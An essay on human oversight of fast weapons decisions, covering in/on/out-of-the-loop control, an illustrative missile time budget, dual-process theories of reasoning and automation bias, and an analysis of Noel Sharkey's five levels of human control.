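# Automatic and Deliberative Reasoning in Human Oversight of Fast Weapons Decisions

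## How people supervise weapons that act within seconds

Human oversight of a weapon means that a person watches, approves or can stop an attack that a machine proposes or has already begun. It is a form of what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine does a task and a person monitors it and steps in when it goes wrong. Armed forces have relied on this arrangement for decades in air defence, and now also in software that picks targets on the ground, partly so that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), the main US policy, defines one class of supervised weapon by the operator's ability to step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and critic of autonomous weapons, has argued that this safeguard fails when people have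 no time to think.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, distinguishes supervision from two other ways of controlling a weapon, which are limits on the weapon itself (which types of target it may attack, for how long and over what area) and control of its surroundings (e.g. keeping civilians away). A commander can set the limits on the weapon well before an attack, but supervision happens while the weapon is operating, so speed threatens it first.

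### Air defence and targeting software

An air defence system detects and tracks aircraft, missiles or shells with radar and other sensors, then shoots them down. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 such systems, cites an estimate that 89 states operate them. The most common type is the close-in weapon, which a ship carries as its last defence; by one estimate, more than 45 states have about 2,000 of these in total. Bode and Watts link the operator's shrinking role to the speed of the attacker. In the Second World War, gunners tracked enemy planes by hand, helped by sights that corrected for the target's movement. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles later left less time to respond, and the problem became urgent for navies after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967.

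The operator's role depends on the system's mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis, two missile defence systems that work in much the same way. In manual operation, the operator labels a radar track (the moving point that represents one object) as friend, unknown or hostile. The operator bases the label on the track's position, speed, electronic emissions and response to "identification friend or foe", an automatic radio query to which friendly aircraft should reply. In a more automated mode, the computer assigns the label. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer also identifies the threatening tracks, but the operator gives the order to engage. In fully automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its preset criteria unless someone stops it. In guidance from 2002, the US Army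 made automatic mode Patriot's default and warned that the time to decide is "very limited" against ballistic missiles.

Targeting software gives people a different role. It is a decision-support system, which proposes targets or actions that a person may accept or reject. For example, a program might combine drone video with intercepted calls and mark a house as a likely command post for an officer to confirm. The best-known systems are the American Maven Smart System and the Israeli program Lavender. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, the Pentagon made Maven a formal program of record in March 2026, as the intended backbone of its plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services.

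Staff can review the targets that such software proposes over minutes, hours or days rather than seconds, so the pressure comes from the length of the list. For illustration, an officer with ten hours a day for reviewing would have half an hour for each of 20 proposals, but only one minute for each of 600. CSIS expects the volume of data and the pace of operations to exceed what human operators can handle, and treats this as a reason to put AI at the core of the system, with careful evaluation around it. CSIS may well be right about the workload, but its approach also means that the people who remain will check a smaller share of what the software does.

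### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers usually describe the human role in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) plainly defines the three usual terms for a person's place in that loop.

With a human *in the loop*, the machine does part of the job, then stops and waits for a person. For example, according to The Washington Times (2024), Israel's Iron Dome detects a rocket and predicts its path, and a human decides whether to launch an interceptor.

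When a human is *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that US warships have carried since 1980, works this way in its automatic mode. A person normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when more threats are coming in than a human can track and engage (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). On-the-loop control gives the person a veto window, the time they have to stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead. If a launcher will fire six seconds after it marks a track as hostile, the officer on watch has a six-second veto window.

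When a human is *out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of a mine, which needs no further human decision once somebody has armed it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the categories of US policy: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised autonomous weapons have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have neither. Some weapons, including Patriot, fit more than one category. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a lawyer describing a system that can run in any of the three ways, depending on its operator's preference. In a first-hand account for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), a psychologist who had known Patriot since the late 1970s called its semi-automatic mode "very much an operator-in-the-loop system" and its automatic mode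 a significant jump beyond that.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which steps the loop includes. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which later switches on its own radar and steers itself to the target. A human is in the loop if it includes the launch, but not if it covers only the final approach.

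Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, would drop the "loop" vocabulary because it suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not for a human in the loop. On Horowitz's reading, both the commander who authorises a weapon and the operator who switches it on exercise that judgement. The rival standard, meaningful human control, requires a person to have real rather than nominal control over each attack. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and the US government has consistently opposed it.

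Horowitz's objection is sound for a missile that nobody can recall, but it has less force where the policy depends on an operator to stop a bad engagement. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before use. The Department of Defense exempts weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that an operator supervises them and that they target objects, not people. Horowitz defends the exemption by arguing that such weapons have existed for decades and that the ordinary reviews are enough. But supervision is one of the conditions for the exemption, and these attacks leave a supervisor the least time to act.

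These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS wants the new text to cover targeting software as well as the weapons it commands, while Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends the more modest step of tightening the wording for categories that people "routinely" confuse.

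### A time budget for one missile

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much time an air defence operator has. Its figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon.

In a hypothetical attack, a missile flies towards a ship at 1 km per second, and the ship's radar detects it at 40 km, 40 seconds before it would arrive. The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking. They want to destroy the missile at least 10 km away, so they cannot use the last 10 seconds. Their interceptor, which also averages 1 km per second, needs 10 seconds to reach the meeting point. The radar and computer take 8 seconds to establish a steady track and classify it, and another 4 seconds pass before the track is on the display and the operator has found it.

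| Item | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Flight of the missile from detection to the ship | 40 |
| Last 10 km, kept as a safety margin | −10 |
| Flight of the interceptor to the meeting point | −10 |
| Tracking and classification | −8 |
| Display and noticing | −4 |
| **Left for a human decision** | **8** |

In general, the time left is (D − d)/v − d/u − s, where D is the missile's distance at detection, d is its distance at intercept, v is its speed, u is the interceptor's average speed, and s is the number of seconds that tracking and display take. The figures above give 30 − 10 − 12 = 8 seconds.

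The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A radar that detected the missile at 60 km would give the operator 28 seconds. If the crew accepted an intercept at 5 km, they would have 18 seconds but less room for a second attempt. A missile at 2 km per second leaves −7 seconds, so the interceptor would have to launch before the operator saw the track. In that case a person can only decide beforehand, by switching on the automatic mode. Four missiles arriving together would cut the original 8 seconds to 2 for each.

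Within those 8 seconds the operator is supposed to look at position, speed, emissions and the friend-or-foe reply, and judge whether the computer has read them correctly. If the system needs approval and the operator does nothing, no interceptor launches, and a real missile gets closer. If the operator has only a veto and does nothing, the interceptor launches, and if the track was a friendly aircraft, its crew may die. Bode and Watts argue that this distinction can disappear in practice, because at machine speed a required approval becomes a veto with a time limit. They even class the approval of machine-selected targets as "on the loop", where many others would class it as "in the loop". Whether so little time makes approval meaningless is an empirical question that the number of seconds alone cannot settle, because a trained operator may see in three seconds what a novice would miss in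 thirty.

Some militaries have accepted that certain attacks are too fast for this kind of decision. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised automatic defences against attacks that would be over before a human could respond. Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, leave even less time to respond. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, asks whether people should give up the power to start and stop the automation and keep control only over its planning.

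### How a supervisor can go wrong

A supervisor may trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of seeking evidence. For example, an operator might accept the label "hostile" without checking the track's speed. Kahn and colleagues describe two kinds of mistake that usually result. A commission error means acting on the machine's wrong advice, such as firing at a friendly jet because the computer has classified it as a missile. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a crew overlooks an approaching drone because no alarm has sounded.

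Automation complacency is a related failing in which a person checks the machine less than the task requires, usually because it has been reliable. A watch officer who stops comparing the machine's labels with the radio traffic after months of correct labels has become complacent, even if no accident follows. This problem is awkward for designers because a more reliable machine gives its supervisor fewer reasons to stay alert.

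The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. An analyst shows it by removing a correctly identified rocket launcher from the list because the program was wrong about another one last week. Kahn and colleagues discuss the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988 as a case of bias against the machine, because the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew did not take in the information.

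Operators can accept wrong proposals and reject right ones, so how often they overrule a system is a poor measure of their supervision. An operator who rejects one in ten proposals at random looks independent but corrects few errors. To tell wrong proposals from right ones, an operator needs evidence other than the system's recommendation, and time to weigh it.

Psychologists distinguish automatic reasoning, which is fast and needs little attention or working memory, from deliberative reasoning, which is slow and effortful and relies on both. Daniel Kahneman popularised them as System 1 and System 2. An operator with 8 seconds, or an officer with 600 names to get through by evening, will have to rely on automatic reasoning for much of the work. Can a person with so little time, or so many cases, correct the machine?

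## Psychological theory: automatic and deliberative reasoning

Psychologists first separated automatic from deliberative processing in laboratory tasks far simpler than air defence, such as looking for a letter on a screen. The theory that grew from this work describes how people catch their own initial mistakes, so it is also relevant to how a supervisor might catch a machine's. Sharkey uses it to list four liabilities of automatic reasoning. Psychologists still dispute parts of the theory, including whether there are two kinds of reasoning and how much people can get right without deliberation.

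### From letter searches to two kinds of reasoning

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, describe experiments in which people memorised up to four characters and then watched 20 frames flash by, each showing up to four more. They had to report any memorised character that appeared. In one version, targets never served as distractors, so a person might always look for digits among consonants. In the other, a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. People did much worse as the number of characters to compare grew when the roles kept changing, but the number hardly affected their performance when the roles were fixed.

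The two researchers concluded that people searched in two ways. Controlled search goes through the items one by one and takes a lot of attention, but people can change or even reverse it at will. Automatic detection processes all the items at once and needs little attention, but it develops only with practice and is hard to suppress afterwards.

Another experiment followed four newcomers as they practised searching for one fixed set of consonants among another. They found just over half of the targets at first, reached 90% after about 900 trials, and were still at about 90% after 1,500. After 2,100 trials the researchers swapped the targets and distractors and told the participants. Despite knowing this, the participants kept their old habit. Their hit rate fell well below its starting level and took about 2,100 trials to return to 90%. A radar operator who has learned over the years to disregard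 a certain kind of track might have similar trouble if an enemy began to use it, even after a briefing.

Other psychologists drew similar distinctions in learning, social judgement and reasoning. Keith Stanovich grouped them in 1999 under the labels System 1 and System 2. Kahneman adopted these labels in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), but Stanovich has since dropped them. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2", because "system" wrongly suggests two places in the brain. Automatic reasoning covers many unrelated processes, from emotional reactions to well-practised skills. Evans and Stanovich also reduce the definition to a few properties and treat the rest as typical but not essential.

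| | Automatic reasoning | Deliberative reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Defining** | Starts by itself when something triggers it; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; can keep an imagined situation apart from the real one |
| **Only typical** | Fast, unconscious, handles many things at once, often biased | Slow, conscious, goes step by step, often correct |

People use working memory to hold and manipulate a small amount of information for a few seconds. An officer relies on it when asking what a track would be doing now if it were an airliner, because they must keep the imagined airliner separate from the "hostile" symbol on the display.

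Deliberation can also be quick and careless, and automatic reasoning is often right. Evans and Stanovich expect automatic reasoning to do well in a "benign" environment, where people have practised using the available cues and nobody exploits their reliance on them. In a "hostile" environment, the familiar cues are missing, or other people have learned which cues trigger a response and arrange them to their own advantage. Their examples are advertising and supermarket layout. War fits the description better than either, because an enemy who knows which signs an operator trusts has a strong reason to imitate them.

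### How a second thought corrects the first

Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich all hold that automatic reasoning produces a first answer, which stands unless deliberation overrides it. Suppose a computer marks a track as hostile and the operator's first answer is to agree, although the track is climbing slowly along a civil air route. To correct that answer, the operator has to notice the mismatch, hold back the response, look for evidence and then change the answer.

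De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, supposes that automatic reasoning can produce several answers at once, and that people start to deliberate when two of them are about equally strong. This would explain how an operator can notice a conflict between answers before deliberating. If only deliberation could produce the right answer, the operator would already have to be deliberating to notice that it conflicted with the automatic one. De Neys suggests the formula U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|, where U is the person's uncertainty and I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. In this model, deliberation begins when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls back below it.

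For example, if the threshold is 0.7, an operator who feels "hostile" at 0.9 and "airliner" at 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.4 and does not stop to think. If training has made the slow climb a more striking sign, so that "airliner" reaches 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.8 and the operator starts to check. If the display shows only the computer's label, nothing suggests an airliner and the uncertainty is 0.1. On this account, an operator who can see less evidence may feel more certain.

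Divided attention can have the same effect as the bare display, because an operator busy with another track may never notice the climb. Laboratory researchers similarly explain complacency by where a person's attention goes. Confidence can also keep people from noticing the conflict. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which people who felt sure of a first answer spent less time rethinking it, even in tasks where confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

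Holding back the response also takes working memory, which a second task or worry about the attack may already occupy. In a weapon system, holding back depends on the controls as well, because an operator who has only a veto would have to stop the launch before thinking it over.

The search for evidence needs the most time, since the operator has to check altitude, speed and the friend-or-foe reply one after another, and a deadline may end the search after the first item. Even with enough time, people may search for the wrong thing. In a classic card puzzle, most people pick the cards mentioned in the question, then justify their choice as logical. De Neys's *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists such justification as one of deliberation's regular functions, alongside controlling a response, generating a new one and regulation. In a commentary on De Neys's model,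 Sirota suggests that a reasoner may compare the value of justifying the first answer with the value of correcting it, and choose to justify it. A supervisor who expects an inquiry might well find the computer's answer easier to justify.

Finally, the operator has to give up the first answer and act on the new one before the veto window closes. Deliberation may stop too early, because one fact that seems to confirm the computer's label can bring the operator's uncertainty back below the threshold. Stress could interfere with all of these steps if worry uses up working memory.

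Experiments with logic puzzles support the idea that deliberation depends on time and working memory. Evans and Stanovich give this invalid argument as an example: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like this one, 71% of the time, but accepted those with unbelievable conclusions only 10% of the time. When experimenters added a deadline or a memory task, people judged the logic less accurately and relied more on whether they believed the conclusion. If the task had merely become harder, they should have made more random mistakes. The equivalent for a supervisor would be relying more on whichever answer came to mind first.

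### The dispute over two kinds of reasoning

The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that the traits on lists like the one above do not reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer made the same objection by counting the possible combinations. Six pairs of traits can combine in 64 ways, but a strict two-type theory allows only two.

In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that nobody has shown a correlation even among four of the central traits: consciousness, efficiency, intention and control. They want psychologists to abandon the two types. One of their examples, relayed in the online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, most people first think of 10 cents, although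 the answer is 5 cents. They can't help thinking of 10 cents, but they think of it only because they intend to solve the puzzle, so the response is both intentional and uncontrollable.

Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans, Stanovich and De Neys, replied that a dual-process theory needs only one defining difference and that its critics were attacking an outdated list of differences. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining difference unconnected to any other would predict nothing. They also quoted passages in which the same defenders still described automatic reasoning as fast and deliberation as slow.

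That answer is right that the theory needs some correlations to be useful. For human oversight, however, it needs only the correlation between using working memory and taking time, which experiments with deadlines and memory tasks reasonably support. Whether deliberation is also conscious, abstract or based on rules makes little difference to an operator who has 8 seconds to decide.

Other critics accept that people think faster or slower but see this as a difference of degree, not of kind. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, find little reason to keep the distinction and treat reasoning as a decision based on several cues. Brain imaging evidence is also mixed. Evans and Stanovich cite studies in which logical reasoning and belief-based responses activated different brain regions, whereas *Old Wine in a New Bottle* (2026) describes an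 experiment on judging facial expressions that found common networks for both ways of thinking. De Neys (2021) concluded that there was not yet good evidence to determine whether reasoning involves one process or two.

Two experiments from 2026 support the view that intuitive and deliberate decisions rely on a single process, at least for some tasks. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, asked 128 people to choose the better of two stocks 60 times. Each time, a table showed the predictions of four experts and how often each had been right before. The researchers told one group to decide intuitively and quickly, and the other to take its time and reflect. The quick group took 5.6 seconds on average and chose the statistically better stock 87% of the time, while the reflective group took 9.2 seconds and reached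 91%. One model, in which all the cues influence each other until a coherent picture emerges, best accounted for most people's choices in both groups. The instruction to reflect did not make step-by-step strategies more common.

In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, Glöckner and Jekel (2026) obtained a similar result by comparing more and less reflective people instead of different instructions. Among 249 participants, those who scored higher on a test of reflection made better choices, but the same model fitted both high and low scorers.

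These results are encouraging for fast supervision, since 5.6 seconds would fit into an 8-second window. But the participants had no strict deadline, and they saw all the evidence in one small table that also showed how reliable each source was. None of the evidence was meant to mislead them. An operator's task is different if the display hides the evidence or an enemy falsifies it.

### When the first answer is already right

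The older theory assumes that people solve tricky problems by correcting a wrong first answer. De Neys reviews experiments that tested this by having participants answer once under a tight deadline, often while holding something else in memory, and then again with as much time as they liked. Those who were right at the end had usually been right from the start, though some had corrected a wrong first answer.

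Many who answered wrongly also seemed to sense a problem. They took longer and felt less confident than on similar problems without a trap, even when a deadline or a memory task limited their deliberation. De Neys points out that in a large study of common reasoning errors, such constraints lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%.

De Neys admits that no experiment can completely rule out a little deliberation in the first few seconds. Psychologists also disagree about where correct first answers come from. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (2025) supports the view that people can grasp logical structure automatically. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) examines whether people are instead using a simpler shortcut that happens to give the logical answer.

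In De Neys's model, correct intuitions come mainly from practice. Adults can quickly compare 1 in 10 with 9 in 100 because they learned fractions at school. The comparable skill for a supervisor is recognising at a glance that the computer has misread a track, which few operators can have practised for years. De Neys's findings therefore give more reason for optimism about fast supervision than the older theory does, but mainly for people who have already seen many of the machine's mistakes.

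### When to trust an expert's intuition

In the 1980s, Gary Klein and colleagues studied people who were good at quick judgement, the commanders of fire crews, to learn how they make decisions without time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two that the researchers had expected them to weigh. The commanders recognised the situation from more than a decade of experience, imagined carrying out the action that came to mind, and adjusted it if they foresaw a problem. They turned to the next most plausible action only when they could not easily fix the first. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making.

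In this method, recognising the situation is automatic, but imagining how a plan will turn out is what Evans and Stanovich call deliberation. Under a very short deadline, the commander could still recognise the situation but would not have time to check that judgement by imagining the outcome.

Kahneman's experience gave less reason to trust expert judgment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. Statistics from the officer school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty persisted.

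In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein examined their disagreement about expert intuition and found that they agreed on most points. They would trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They consider the expert's own confidence a poor guide to whether the intuition is right. In one of their examples, nurses in a unit for newborn babies could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. Infections produce regular signs, and the nurses soon learned from the tests whether they had been right.

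A radar operator's work meets the first condition in part. Aircraft obey physical limits, and airliners mostly keep to known routes and heights, so an experienced operator can learn what ordinary traffic looks like. Attacks are much rarer, and an attacker may try to look like ordinary traffic. The computer's mistakes may follow no pattern visible on the display. Feedback is similarly uneven. An operator soon learns that a supposed airliner has behaved like one, but may spend a whole career without seeing a real missile attack or a false "hostile" label that matters. A simulator can present both and give prompt feedback, but only for the kinds of attack and error its designers thought of.

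It is doubtful that either condition holds for someone reviewing a list of suspected fighters. Phone contacts and movements may be only weakly related to membership of an armed group, and this link can change when people swap phones or flee their homes. Poor feedback is the bigger problem. After a strike, the reviewer may never learn who the dead person was, or may learn it from an assessment that relies on the same data as the original proposal. If the reviewer rejects a name, there may be no result to learn from. A reviewer can therefore become quicker and more confident without becoming more accurate, much as Kahneman did with the officer candidates. Both conditions are more likely to hold for lists of objects, because a rocket launcher has a recognisable shape and later images may show whether the analyst was right.

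### Predictions for supervisors

For people who supervise weapons, these theories lead to several predictions that evidence could contradict.

1. Less time or a second task should push mistakes towards the answer that comes to mind first. If supervisors have seen the machine's recommendation and trust it, they should make more commission errors. If they already expect an attack, they may instead overrule a machine that has correctly identified an airliner. An equal rise in mistakes of every kind would suggest only that the task had become harder.

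2. A deadline should do most harm when the machine is wrong and the signs of its mistake are unfamiliar. It should do little harm when a practised operator can recognise the mistake on sight. The older theory implies a large effect of deadlines on hard cases generally, while De Neys's work implies a smaller one.

3. Extra time should help only supervisors who have a reason for doubt and evidence other than the recommendation. Without these, they should become more confident, or better at explaining their decisions, but no more accurate.

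4. Experience should improve supervision where feedback is prompt and clear. Long-serving reviewers of target lists should otherwise be no better than newer ones at finding wrong entries, though probably faster.

5. When an enemy changes tactics or a software update changes the machine's typical mistakes, experienced operators should get worse for a time, and may do worse than beginners.

The theory does not clearly predict how fear of error affects supervisors. Fear might lower the threshold for deliberation, so that supervisors check more cases, or it might take up the working memory they need for checking. It could also influence which answer they try to justify. A supervisor who fears blame for shooting down an airliner and one who fears blame for letting a missile through might study the same track equally hard and reach opposite decisions.

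## Sharkey's guidelines for human control of weapons

In April 2018, governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They broadly agreed that people should keep control of weapons, but did not agree on what counts as control. Sharkey used psychology to propose an answer in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a short working paper written for the talks. He wrote it as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots.

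Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, had already suggested classifying weapons by how much control a person has instead of how autonomous the machine is. Sharkey argued that combining the best abilities of people and computers would protect civilians better than handing control to programs, and that clear levels of control would show who was responsible for an attack. Sharkey and Brehm (2014) had published an early version of the five levels in *Losing control of our humanity*.

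### Four liabilities of automatic reasoning

Following Kahneman, Sharkey argues that stress or pressure to decide quickly easily disrupts deliberation. A hurried supervisor then has only automatic reasoning to rely on, which Sharkey considers unfit for judging targets because it has four liabilities.

Automatic reasoning neglects ambiguity and suppresses doubt. A person accepts the first answer that comes to mind and does not look for others, so something that might be a legitimate target seems certain to be one.

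Automatic reasoning also leads people to invent causes and intentions by joining fragments of information into a story. In Sharkey's example, an observer sees people loading muckrakes (long-handled tools for shifting dung) onto a truck and thinks they are loading rifles.

An operator who reasons automatically, without deliberating, will very probably accept a target that a computer suggests (automation bias). Confirmation bias then leads the operator to pick out information that fits what they already believe.

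Finally, automatic reasoning ignores absent evidence, a tendency Kahneman calls "what you see is all there is". For example, a man firing a rifle may look like a hostile fighter, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

Sharkey's examples are hypothetical and don't show how often such mistakes happen. The claim about doubt may also be too strong. In the experiments that De Neys reviewed, many people who gave a wrong first answer were slower and less confident, even under a deadline. But a faint doubt does little for an operator who has no time to follow it up. Ignoring absent evidence may be the most serious liability for people who supervise software, because the program largely determines what they see. An operator who sees only a rifle has no particular reason to ask about goats.

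### One truck at five levels of control

Sharkey's levels run from a person who deliberates before any attack to a machine that attacks alone.

| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| **2** | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
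| **3** | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| **4** | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| **5** | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

A hypothetical case based on the muckrakes shows how the levels differ. At dusk a drone films four farm workers beside a barn, loading long, thin objects onto a pickup truck. A targeting program classifies the workers as fighters moving rifles, but film from an hour earlier shows them clearing dung out of the barn.

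At Level 1 the officer watches the film without a recommendation from the program. The officer knows the area, can see what is happening there now, and has time to consider what the people are doing, whether an attack is necessary and whom else it might hurt. The officer will probably wonder why anyone would store rifles in a working barn, find the earlier film and leave the truck alone. But the four liabilities are part of human reasoning, so an officer who expected an ambush might see rifles even without a recommendation.

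At Level 2 the program lists six possible targets with the truck at the top. Sharkey would accept this if the officer assessed each target and could conclude that none was permissible. Sharkey and Brehm added that the officer should be able to pick the target likely to cause the least harm to civilians. Sharkey is particularly worried about ranked lists, because people tend to take the first item unless they have enough time and few distractions. The officer could look at the earlier film for all six targets in half an hour, but with only three minutes might well choose the truck because it came first.

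At Level 3 the officer sees only the truck, with a request for approval. Sharkey rejects this because experiments have shown that people come to trust a computer's solutions and stop looking for contrary information. The paper cites Mary Cummings's study of an interface for Tomahawk missiles, in which operators became less accurate when the computer was wrong. The officer could still open the earlier film, but the task does not prompt them to.

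At Level 4 the program will attack in 20 seconds unless the officer objects. Sharkey expects all four liabilities to operate here, and cites the Patriot system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the Iraq war. The officer sees long objects and the word "rifles", and the veto window closes before the earlier film has loaded. Sharkey also rejects vetoes for a legal reason, which would hold even if operators turned out to be very good at quick decisions. Under the laws of war, soldiers must presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, and a veto reverses this because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects.

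At Level 5 nobody looks at the truck, so the psychology of supervision no longer applies. Sharkey and Brehm rejected such weapons partly because target recognition in 2014 could hardly tell a truck from a tank among trees. Image recognition has improved greatly since then. Their other reason, which does not depend on the technology, is that recognising an object correctly does not establish that it is a legitimate target or that the attack as a whole is permissible.

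Sharkey ends with five necessary conditions for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

1. have full awareness of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as whether the target is still legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, on whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and on the harm it may do incidentally or by accident;
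5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

These conditions are strict. Few commanders have "full" awareness of a target area, and a gun crew cannot call back a shell after firing it. Read literally, the conditions would rule out much ordinary artillery as well as autonomous weapons, so they work better as a description of the ideal than as a minimum.

### The argument step by step

Sharkey's case against approval and short vetoes can be stated as five premises and a conclusion.

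1. A lawful attack requires a person to assess deliberately whether the target is legitimate, whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and what other harm it may do.
2. Automatic reasoning cannot make this assessment reliably, because of its four liabilities.
3. Deliberation needs time, attention and memory, and stress or pressure easily disrupts it.
4. People who only have to approve a computer's choice tend to accept it without looking for contrary evidence.
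5. People who have only a short time to veto an attack must rely on automatic reasoning.

**Conclusion:** Approval and short vetoes do not ensure the assessment that the law requires.

Premise 1 is about law, and the other four are about people. The verdict on vetoes follows fairly directly from premises 2, 3 and 5. The verdict on approval depends on premise 4, which does not mention time. An officer at Level 3 might have an hour for each target, and Sharkey does not explain why enough time can make choosing from a list acceptable but not approving a single target. The same program would be at Level 2 if it showed six targets together and at Level 3 if it showed them one after another. Choosing from a list may force people to compare targets, while being asked to approve one may encourage them to say yes, but that is an untested guess. Sharkey has also wavered on this. The article with Brehm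 called approval unacceptable, but a month later, in March 2014, Sharkey allowed that it could be acceptable with adequate time for deliberation.

To refute premise 4, experiments would have to show that people with enough time and access to the underlying evidence reject wrong targets proposed by a program as often as people who judge the same targets unaided. Comparing lists directly with single proposals would test whether the line between Levels 2 and 3 is in the right place. Useful experiments on premise 5 would vary the length of the veto window and include cases where the machine is wrong. Accident investigations can show what real operators looked at before they fired. Reports from wars may show how many minutes people spent on each target, though they rarely establish how many wrong proposals got through.

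Premise 1 depends on treaties, court decisions and how states interpret their duties, so no experiment can establish it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, holds that both law and ethics require a minimum level of human control, and that a weapon beyond human control would be unlawful by its very nature. This supports the premise only in part, because the minimum might not include deliberation about each target. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges arguments that reject autonomous weapons because they are not human, including the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding.

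The legal premise matters so much because the empirical ones do not show that approving a program's recommendations causes more wrongful deaths than unaided judgement. Suppose officers working alone misjudge 10 trucks in every 100 and a program misjudges 4. Officers who approved everything the program recommended would show extreme automation bias but make fewer mistakes. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the same UN talks, similarly argues that taking control away from operators can sometimes carry out human intentions better. Its example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. It also suggests that automating basic tasks could give operators more time to understand the wider situation. Technology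 and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a robotics professor who once flew fighters for the US Navy, raises the question of whether certifying weapons should replace controlling them.

A system that keeps a plane from hitting the ground doesn't need to judge the pilot's intent, because a pilot never wants to hit the ground. Judging whether four people with a truck are fighters is much harder, and nobody can measure a program's error rate in a war that has not yet happened. Sharkey and Brehm point out that an adaptive enemy can jam, hack or deceive the technology, which could quickly turn 4 errors into 40. Still, if a program proved more accurate than officers in the conditions where they used it, Sharkey's case against approval would rest only on the law.

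### Missile defence and the case for exceptions

A crew with eight seconds to stop a missile cannot meet Sharkey's fourth condition. Sharkey and Brehm acknowledged that defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome work too quickly for operators to do much more than switch them on and off, and that armed forces had so far used them in fairly uncluttered areas without civilians. In 2014, Sharkey said such defences may be acceptable against military objects but urged caution about expanding their role. The 2018 guidelines include no exception for them, so the rejection of vetoes appears to cover weapons Sharkey had been willing to tolerate.

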